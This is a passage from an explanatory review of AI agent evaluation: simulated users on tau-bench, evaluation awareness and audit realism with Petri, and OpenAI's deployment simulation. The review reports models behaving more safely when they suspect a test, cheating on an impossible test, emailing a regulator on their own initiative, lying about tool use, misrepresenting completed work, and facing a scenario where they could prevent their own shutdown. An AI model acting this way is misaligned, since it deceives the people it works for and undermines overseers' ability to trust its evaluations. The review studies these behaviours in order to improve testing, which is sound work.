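When something goes wrong, simulated users tend to work around it cooperatively. In one airline task, the customer named a booking that turned out to be for a different trip. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. The simulated user, gpt-4o, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. gpt-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns and people in 8.4%. These figures cover all turns, not just those after a mistake by the agent, so they are weak evidence about reactions to errors.

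Telling the model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertainty, which had been about right at 7%, rose to 13%, the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

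The human participants also disagreed with tau-bench's outcome check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes. The check may still be right in some of these cases, because customers can't see the database and may believe an agent that says it has changed a booking when it hasn't. But a score based only on the database doesn't measure customer satisfaction.

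### Differences between models and between groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues tested an older agent, gpt-4o, and first changed only the model that played the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with gpt-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The comparison with people used 18 retail tasks. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups.

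| US participants | Agent's success rate | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, and the simulated user also matched them less closely. The gap in success between the two groups grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to almost 19 among the oldest. It remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because dialect and race coincided in the sample, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest AAVE group had only 22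 people, about half the usual number, so its figures are the least certain. Among young adults in the three other countries, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the usual cause was the user, who misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who studied only the failures with simulated users would work on the agent's execution and might never see how it copes with a confused customer.

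### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that most simulators make the agent look better than it is. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent did better with simulated users than with real ones on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest tasks. On average, it succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with the American participants. The ECE of 15.1 points is much larger than this 4.8-point difference because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average but not in the ECE.

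The underestimate comes at least partly from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They ran the benchmark five times with gpt-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks at each level of success from 0% to 100%. The hardest three had failed in all five runs, so people could only match or beat the simulated result, and they succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of these tasks may have failed every run through bad luck. A task with a true success rate of 20% will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Running these tasks five more times with the same simulated user would show how much of the 30.8% is due to luck.

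Luck is a less likely explanation for the overestimate. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time, and a rate of 60% leaves room for a difference in either direction. However, this comparison rests on three tasks, and the difficulty levels were unstable. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite and ran everything again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level.

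The mix of tasks also matters. The 18 tasks were spread evenly over the difficulty levels, but gpt-4o succeeded on 67.8% of the full retail set when it also simulated the user, which means the full set has more easy tasks. In all the countries, success on the easiest tasks was higher with simulated users than with real ones. The full set would therefore probably show more inflation than the balanced sample did, which fits the larger study. The two studies used different agents, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

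Both human baselines are also partly simulated, because the participants were playing customers with assigned goals. With no money at stake, they might give up sooner than a real traveller, or put up with more. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their role badly, which may have removed some of the carelessness that real customers show. All the tasks came from retail and airline service, so the results may not carry over to coding or medical advice. Both studies also used the original tau-bench tasks, many of which have errors. An agent can be marked as failing because the answer key is wrong, whoever plays the customer, which would bring the success rates with simulated and human customers closer together and hide some of the gap.

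### Human-like conversation and correct scores

Making simulated users sound more human can move the success rate further from the rate with real users. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested this using 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected. When GPT-5.4 Mini simulated users without a persona, the success rate differed from the human rate by 9 percentage points. With personas from Persona Policies, a method for generating realistic users, the model scored best on both measures of natural conversation, but the difference was 22 points. A persona can make the user less cooperative than the real customer was, or make the task harder.

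Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, compares what people wrote in a conversation with what language models would have written in their place, and turns the differences into written instructions for the simulated user. The results depended heavily on which model received the instructions. When the simulator replayed particular users, CUE cut the error in the success rate from 21 to 12 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, left it at 9 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised it from 21 to 35 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

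In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected from guessing. But annotators may not notice when a simulated user accepts work that the real user would have sent back.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether automatic measures could detect faults in simulated users. They replayed real sessions, in which people and agents had built things such as web apps and games, with simulated users deliberately made faulty in ten ways. Some pursued a different goal, some approved broken work, some switched language, and some favoured one agent over the others. The behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none of the ten faults.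 Measures from three other projects, including *SWE-Together*, each detected five or six. None of the measures detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built measures on three levels. They compare the ranking of agents with a reference ranking, the overall pattern of behaviour with that of real users, and each replay with the goals, constraints and manner of the person it represents. Together the measures detected all ten faults, though the researchers had chosen both the faults and the measures. One fault, cutting conversations short, still brought some of the behaviour scores closer to the human values, because the ordinary simulator talked for longer than real users did. None of the six simulators tested on 351 real sessions was best on all three levels.

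### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may also notice that its user or environment is simulated, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with real users, the test underestimates how often it causes harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that evaluation results could therefore fail to predict behaviour in deployment.

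Some evidence suggests that agents act on suspicions that they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), language models control robots in a simulation, and some of the tasks are hazardous. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. An obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct. It then guessed that it was supposed to pour the liquid for the test, and poured it.

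Much of the research on this problem uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri tests for misconduct such as deception rather than failure to complete a task, but it has the same basic parts as tau-bench. An auditor model reads a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and invents the results of the agent's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript.

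Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of cues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven cues are flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results. Task-driven cues are part of the scenario itself, such as unusual authority given to the agent, and testers often can't remove them without changing what they are testing. The January release added more detailed scenarios and a classifier that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested. But some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities for misconduct had become so well hidden that the models missed them.

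The third version of Petri lets testers change the auditor and the agent separately. *Petri Dish*, an add-on from the nonprofit Meridian Labs, runs the agent inside real coding software such as Claude Code, with its real system prompt and tools. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI company.

### Measuring realism

Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower bound on how often it suspects one, since it may not write its suspicions down. Asking a model to rate a transcript's realism afterwards is also unreliable. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. They preferred the *realism win rate*, for which a judge model compares a test transcript with a real one and picks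 the one it thinks is the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

In the main experiment of a study published in March 2026, the auditor asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug that came with an impossible test, and told it not to edit the tests. The realism win rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The hack rate, which is how often the model cheated, did not change significantly.

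This result is mildly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't show that realism is unimportant. Each condition had only 50 audits, and the judge still identified the test in about two-thirds of the pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested.

Real resources helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one audit, where the agent learned it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero even with the resources. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and also adding the resources raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations in which users had made harmful requests, so a low win rate doesn't always mean the simulation is poor.

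Newer models are hard to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used each tested model as its own judge. They compared standard Petri with a method in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and chooses the most realistic. The second method raised the win rate from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It reached only 7% with Claude Opus 4.8, up from 2%, and 6% with GPT-5.5, up from 1%.

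Misconduct scores rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5, but the scenarios had also changed. The more realistic audits were subtler and built up more gradually. In the earlier audits, GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it faced blatant wrongdoing and had no human to report it to. The more realistic audits no longer included such situations, so the change in its score can't be attributed to reduced suspicion alone.

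The problem persists on ordinary tasks. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, the best win rate from either technique alone was still below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Continuing real conversations may work better. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers resampled a model's replies in conversations from actual use and found evaluation awareness close to the rate in live traffic.

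## Best-case sets: cooperative users and stable conditions

In a best-case scenario, only the agent can cause a failure. In the rebooking example, the traveller states the request plainly, answers when asked and confirms each step. The later flight costs less than the traveller's limit, and nothing in the database changes unless the agent changes it. The traveller shares facts freely but doesn't mention the 24-hour rule, because finding it is the agent's job.

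The policy has to permit the user's request, because an agent with no working plan could pass a task that calls for a refusal. The task can still be long, such as rebooking a family of five on connecting flights, because "best case" describes only the user and the conditions.

Testers also need proof that each scenario has a solution. For tau2-bench's telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues have a program introduce the faults, apply the known repairs, and confirm that the problem is solved after the last repair and not before. For *τ-Knowledge*, a banking extension of tau-bench, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers who had not written the tasks work through at least one valid solution to each task by hand. For the rebooking, a tester would check on a fresh database that the cancellation and the new booking together pass and that the cancellation alone fails.

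### What a failure or a success can show

When an agent fails with cooperative users and stable conditions, the likely causes are a broken task or a missing basic ability. Broken tasks can lower scores a lot. The best agent scores 83.1% on Princeton's cleaned set of airline tasks, but the best score on the uncleaned set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, is 58.8%.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found a missing ability by moving tau2-bench's tasks to the telephone. In its "Clean" condition, a best case for a voice agent, callers have American accents, never interrupt, and call from somewhere quiet. OpenAI's GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the 278 tasks. Under Clean conditions, voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51%. The researchers then reviewed 43 failed Clean calls on tasks that two text models had both solved. They attributed 34 of the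 failures to the agent and nine to the simulated caller. The main obstacle was the identity check, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. Developers who see this problem should fix it before testing with background noise.

Success in a best-case scenario shows only that an agent's plan can work. In a best-case rebooking test, the later flight always has a seat, so an agent that cancels the old ticket before checking for a seat scores the same as one that checks first.

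Some successes are even weaker evidence of what an agent can do. In December 2025, Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard withdrew one agent's results because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

### Removing the user or supplying the plan

Even with a cooperative user, an agent must work out what to do and get another person to do it. To separate these two jobs, Barres and colleagues ran tau2-bench's telecom tasks in three conditions. In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose.

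- In *Default*, the ordinary condition, the agent has to diagnose both faults and talk the customer through the repairs.
- In *No-User*, the agent receives a ticket describing the problem and what would count as solving it, then operates the phone itself.
- In *Oracle Plan*, the agent receives the correct sequence of tool calls, including the customer's, but still has to get the customer to carry out their part.

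Each of the 114 tasks ran four times. The No-User scores below are the Default scores plus the differences the paper reports. In the paper, the Oracle Plan scores appear only as bars in a chart, though the text identifies which model gained more.

| Condition | Agent must plan | Agent must work through the customer | gpt-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | Yes | 34% | 42% |
| No-User | Yes | No | 52% | 67% |
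| Oracle Plan | No | Yes | Above Default | Above Default, by a larger margin |

In Default rollouts, gpt-4.1 fails 66 times out of 100. It still fails 48 times out of 100 when it operates the phone itself, so roughly 48 of the 66 failures come from planning and 18 from having to work through the customer. For o4-mini, roughly 33 of the 58 failures come from planning and 25 from working through the customer. By this count, planning was the bigger problem for both models, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that coordination is a more critical bottleneck than reasoning.

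The subtraction is only approximate. The No-User ticket includes the success criteria, which the agent in the Default condition has to learn from the customer, so part of the gap may come from missing information rather than poor explanation. The simulated customer's mistakes also count as communication failures.

Planning and communication success aren't independent. If they were, the Default score would be the product of the two success rates, and dividing it by the planning rate would give a communication rate of about 0.65 for gpt-4.1 (0.34 / 0.52) and 0.63 for o4-mini (0.42 / 0.67). Supplying the plan should then raise each model's score to its communication rate, a gain of 31 points for gpt-4.1 and 21 for o4-mini. But o4-mini had the larger gain. Barres and colleagues suggest that it was better at using the plan, a skill that the three conditions don't isolate.

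Two further results support this. Rewriting the policy document as a step-by-step workflow raised scores slightly in the Default and No-User conditions but lowered them with the Oracle Plan, perhaps because the agent then had two sets of instructions to reconcile. In the Default condition, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Removing the user raised success by 30 to 40 points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones, where the agents often failed even without a user.

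Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison by supplying documents instead of a plan. Their banking agent normally has to search 698 documents for the rules and the names of some of its tools. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 24.7% of the time when it searched the documents itself, and only 39.7% of the time even when it received every document it needed.

### Where current models stand

The telecom scores above are outdated, since both models are from April 2025. Ray and colleagues report that GPT-5 reached 90% on the same domain in text runs. The table compares early scores with those of the most recent leaders.

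| Domain | Early score | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56% (gpt-4.1, 2025) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, on OpenRouter) |
| Telecom | 34% (gpt-4.1, 2025) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The recent telecom figures come from the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* results page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. A model scoring 99.1% could gain less than a point if the user were removed, so the communication gap that Barres and colleagues measured has nearly disappeared for the leading models on these tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash, a lightweight model, ranks third at 98.8%, so the test no longer separates the strongest models from much smaller ones.

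Banking tasks are still hard for models. The top three on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* are within a point of one another at about 51%, double the best result from March. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking test in its main index, according to an announcement reposted by the newsletter The Code, so the table may be missing newer models that would score higher.

A test that nearly every model passes is still useful as a best-case set. OpenRouter runs the airline tasks to check whether the same model works equally well when different companies host it. Because models normally score well on these tasks, a faulty host is easy to spot.

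### Why pass@k is not a measure of reliability

A best-case set raises an agent's score by using only the easiest user. Reporting pass@k on that set raises the score further, because it counts a scenario as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@8 of 94% if its rollouts are independent.

The banking results show how much the measures can differ. With the documents supplied, Claude Opus 4.5 had a mean success rate of 39.69% and a pass^4 of 26.80%. Over 97 tasks with four rollouts each, it succeeded in 154 of 388 rollouts. It solved 26 tasks all four times, which accounts for 104 of the successes. The other 50 must come from between 17 and 50 tasks that it solved one, two or three times, so its pass@4 is between 44% and 78%. Depending on the measure, a developer could truthfully report that this agent solves 27%, 40% or perhaps three-quarters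 of the tasks.

Only the first two figures describe what a bank's or an airline's customers would experience, since customers can't pick the best of several rollouts. Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model tested. It also reports that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily.

pass@k does have a use in a best-case set, which is to diagnose failures. If an agent fails all of twenty rollouts, the tester should first check that the task can be solved. If it succeeds once, the task is probably sound and the agent has the basic ability but uses it unreliably.

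### The best case as a baseline for harder sets

A score of 72% with vague travellers doesn't show whether the vagueness caused the failures, because the agent might fail the same tasks with clear travellers. Testers therefore run each scenario twice and change only the traveller's behaviour, keeping the same goal, starting database, policy and model playing the user. If they also made the flight full, they couldn't tell which change caused a failure.

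The loss can then be expressed in two ways. If the success rate is *b* in the best case and *h* in the harder one, the absolute loss is *b* − *h* and the relative loss is (*b* − *h*)/*b*. The two can rank agents differently, as these invented figures for two airline agents show:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the clear traveller | 90% | 60% |
| Success with the vague traveller | 72% | 45% |
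| Absolute loss | 18 points | 15 points |
| Relative loss | 20% | 25% |

When travellers are vague, Agent A's success rate falls from 90% to 72% and Agent B's falls from 60% to 45%. A loses more successes per 100 travellers (18 against 15) because it started with more, but it loses a smaller share of them (a fifth against a quarter). A looks worse again when failures are compared, since its failures nearly triple, from 10 to 28 per 100, while B's rise from 40 to 55. A still serves vague travellers far better. An airline choosing between the agents should compare the 72% and 45% success rates, which are missing from a report that gives only the loss.

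Published results show the same reversal between absolute and relative losses. Ray and colleagues took the Clean retail calls and added interruptions, murmurs of "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people. OpenAI's voice agent dropped from 71% to 57%, a loss of 14 points or 19.8%. Google's dropped from 45% to 33%, which the paper gives as 11 points after rounding, or 25.5%. In the banking tests, when GPT-5.2 had to search the files itself, it lost 7.2 points with high reasoning effort and 4.1 without reasoning, but the relative losses were 22% and 26%.

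These examples show how the arithmetic works, but they don't establish which voice agent copes better with interruptions. There were 114 retail tasks, so if the two sets of calls were independent, a loss like OpenAI's would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, much more than the three-point difference between the two agents. xAI's agent scored four points higher with the interruptions than without them, probably by chance.

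Matching scenarios reduces this uncertainty because some tasks are hard for every agent in any condition, and comparing results task by task accounts for that. Ray and colleagues made this comparison for the full "Realistic" condition, which combines interruptions with noise and varied accents. They pooled two retail runs per condition, then randomly swapped the Clean and Realistic results within each task 100,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. The drop in performance from Clean to Realistic was statistically significant for all three agents.

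Developers can also use matched runs to choose which trajectories to read. The researchers selected tasks that most of the voice agents completed under Clean conditions but not under Realistic ones, and examined the 48 failed calls. The agent was at fault in 43. Sixteen of those were transcription errors, as expected on a noisy line, but another sixteen were logic errors.

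## Average-case sets: reproducing ordinary use

An airline may know that its agent can rebook a cooperative traveller and still have no idea how many of next month's travellers the agent will fail. That depends on how often each situation comes up. If situation s makes up a share p(s) of ordinary use, and the agent fails in it with probability f(s), the failure rate in service is

$$R = \sum_s p(s)\, f(s)$$

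A situation includes the user, the request and the state of the airline's systems. Testers can estimate f by running the agent, but p depends on customers, and hand-written tasks like those in tau-bench contain no information about it.

The rate also needs a unit. Suppose nine in ten travellers finish in five messages and the tenth argues for thirty messages. Travellers who argue are 10% of the total but send 40% of the messages, so they count four times as much in a rate per message as in a rate per traveller.

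Once an agent is in service, developers can measure its rate of misbehaviour directly. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes classifiers that check 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 runs, for misbehaviour. On a fixed set of runs, the overall prevalence was about 29%, and the most common problems were ignored instructions and failed tool calls. Testers can predict this rate before release by sampling situations from real use, or by building simulated users and fitting their behaviour to records of real ones.

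### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled real use. They work at OpenAI, and their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in service. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a *prefix*, and delete the rest.
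2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

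Holding the graders fixed in step 4 keeps the comparison fair, because a grader that misses a third of all cases lowers both the forecast and the measured real rate by the same factor.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

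### How the forecasts compared with real rates

The main alternative was *Challenging Prompts*, a test that OpenAI already used for release decisions. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It can show that one model does worse than another, but models fail on it far more often than in ordinary use.

The researchers first tested whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7.

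Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where no model had given an unsafe reply to the test prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, deployment simulation has a much smaller lead, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. The reported correlation between forecast and real rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right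 will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, repeating the rates of the previous release, GPT-5.2, gives a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error of about a factor of 1.5. Both are almost the same as the simulation's figures for that release.

The formal test gave a similar result. Deployment simulation was closer than last release's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better. A few categories show how this happened:

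| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though that rate had more than tripled. Its poor forecast for fabricated facts offset this success. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast.

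Williams and colleagues point out that, where rates had changed a lot, deployment simulation predicted the new rate better than last release's rate did in 8 of 11 categories. This comparison favours the simulation, because last release's rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. A developer could still use the simulation by looking closely at any category where it predicts a big change.

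The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely in advance, did not significantly beat either baseline. The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but the advantage weakened to p = 0.047 when the researchers corrected a mistake in the baseline. They had seen the results by then, so they don't count the final test as confirmation.

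Evidence for the audit in step 3 comes from a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of simulated replies showed that the method would have caught it before release. The behavior was unusually common in that model, which made it easier to find. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, so testers need other methods for rarer failures.

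### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model bring different conversations from users of the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) is the real rate, then

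$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the environment error. Both rates use the same model and source of prefixes, so apart from chance only the environment can make them differ. The second ratio is the prefix error, because only the prefixes change. The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older prefixes double it, the forecast is exactly right by accident.

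The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but can't stop users' behavior from changing from month to month.

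The prefix error may not be as small elsewhere, because people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for much the same things. If an airline replaces an agent that only answers questions with one that can rebook flights, travellers will start making requests that appear nowhere in the old conversations. The researchers describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and warn against applying the results to big changes in what a model can do.

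Rates changed a good deal from week to week, even under one model. In the typical category, they varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. Recent conversations are therefore probably a better source of prefixes than a long history.

Forecasts get worse when the prefixes are much older. When researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion post, OpenAI notes that the errors were largest where people's use of ChatGPT had changed most, especially for technical and agentic work. Outside auditors without access to private conversations can still get a rough forecast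 this way, but it will be least accurate for the agents that most need testing.

### Whether the model notices

Replayed conversations also contain few of the clues that make a model suspect it is being tested. Researchers had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations and compared the replays with real traffic and a range of ordinary evaluations.

| Measure | Real traffic | Deployment simulation | Ordinary evaluations |
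|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how graders or overseers will react | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Continuing its own conversations is easy for a model because the earlier replies sound like its own, but in a real forecast it continues an older model's conversations. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

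It is less clear how much suspicion changes what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety evaluations of agents with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when watched. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Agents may therefore do worse in artificial scenarios because they misunderstand what the testers want, and an average-case set built from such scenarios could make an agent look more dangerous than it is.

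### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Most of these results come from chat. An agent's reply may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the conditions those calls depended on no longer exist when the request is replayed. If an airline replays last month's rebooking request today, the flight has already left. Connecting an untested agent to the live booking system would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

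The researchers instead had a language model produce the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the new model and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could actually run commands
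- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, about what guessing would produce. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in alternating rounds, so the judge wasn't easy to fool, but both used the same underlying model and could share blind spots.

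A simulated result can look real and still be wrong. A simulated booking system might report three free seats on a full flight, and no judge could detect the error from the transcript. Comparing misbehaviour rates in simulation with real ones is therefore more informative than judging whether transcripts look real. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. In the same test, GPT-5.5, still unreleased, misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

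### What one regenerated reply leaves out

Suppose a traveller asked an airline's old agent to move a basic economy booking. The agent refused, and the traveller replied, "Fine, I'll keep it." A new agent, given the same conversation up to the refusal, offers to cancel the booking for a refund and book the later flight. The recorded reply no longer fits because it responded to a refusal, and nobody knows how the traveller would have responded to the new offer.

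Deployment simulation therefore stops after the new reply. It can show whether the offer follows the airline's rules and whether the agent is honest about the price, but not whether the traveller would understand the plan, object to the cost or take more than 24 hours to decide. To measure how often travellers end up on the right flight, a tester needs somebody to play the traveller from that point on.

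Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of how often a single reply contains misbehaviour. This finding doesn't apply to success rates, because whether an agent finishes a rebooking depends on the whole exchange.

Prefixes also reflect the old agent's behaviour. If it always asked for the booking code first, every prefix that runs past that exchange already contains the code, so the test can't show whether the new agent would have asked for it. If the old agent annoyed travellers, the new agent has to deal with annoyance it might not have caused.

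### Fitting simulated users to real ones

A simulated user can react to whatever the agent proposes, but the simulated users, taken together, also need to behave like real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) introduces *Persona Policies*, a method that automatically searches for instructions that produce this realistic behavior. Each persona is a short text, added to the simulated user's brief, that changes only how the user talks.

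The search improves the personas indirectly, by improving a small program that writes them. Given a task, the program has a language model propose a group of users together, so that they differ from one another, and then expands each proposal into detailed instructions. The starting program varied how terse, sceptical, frustrated and vague the users were.

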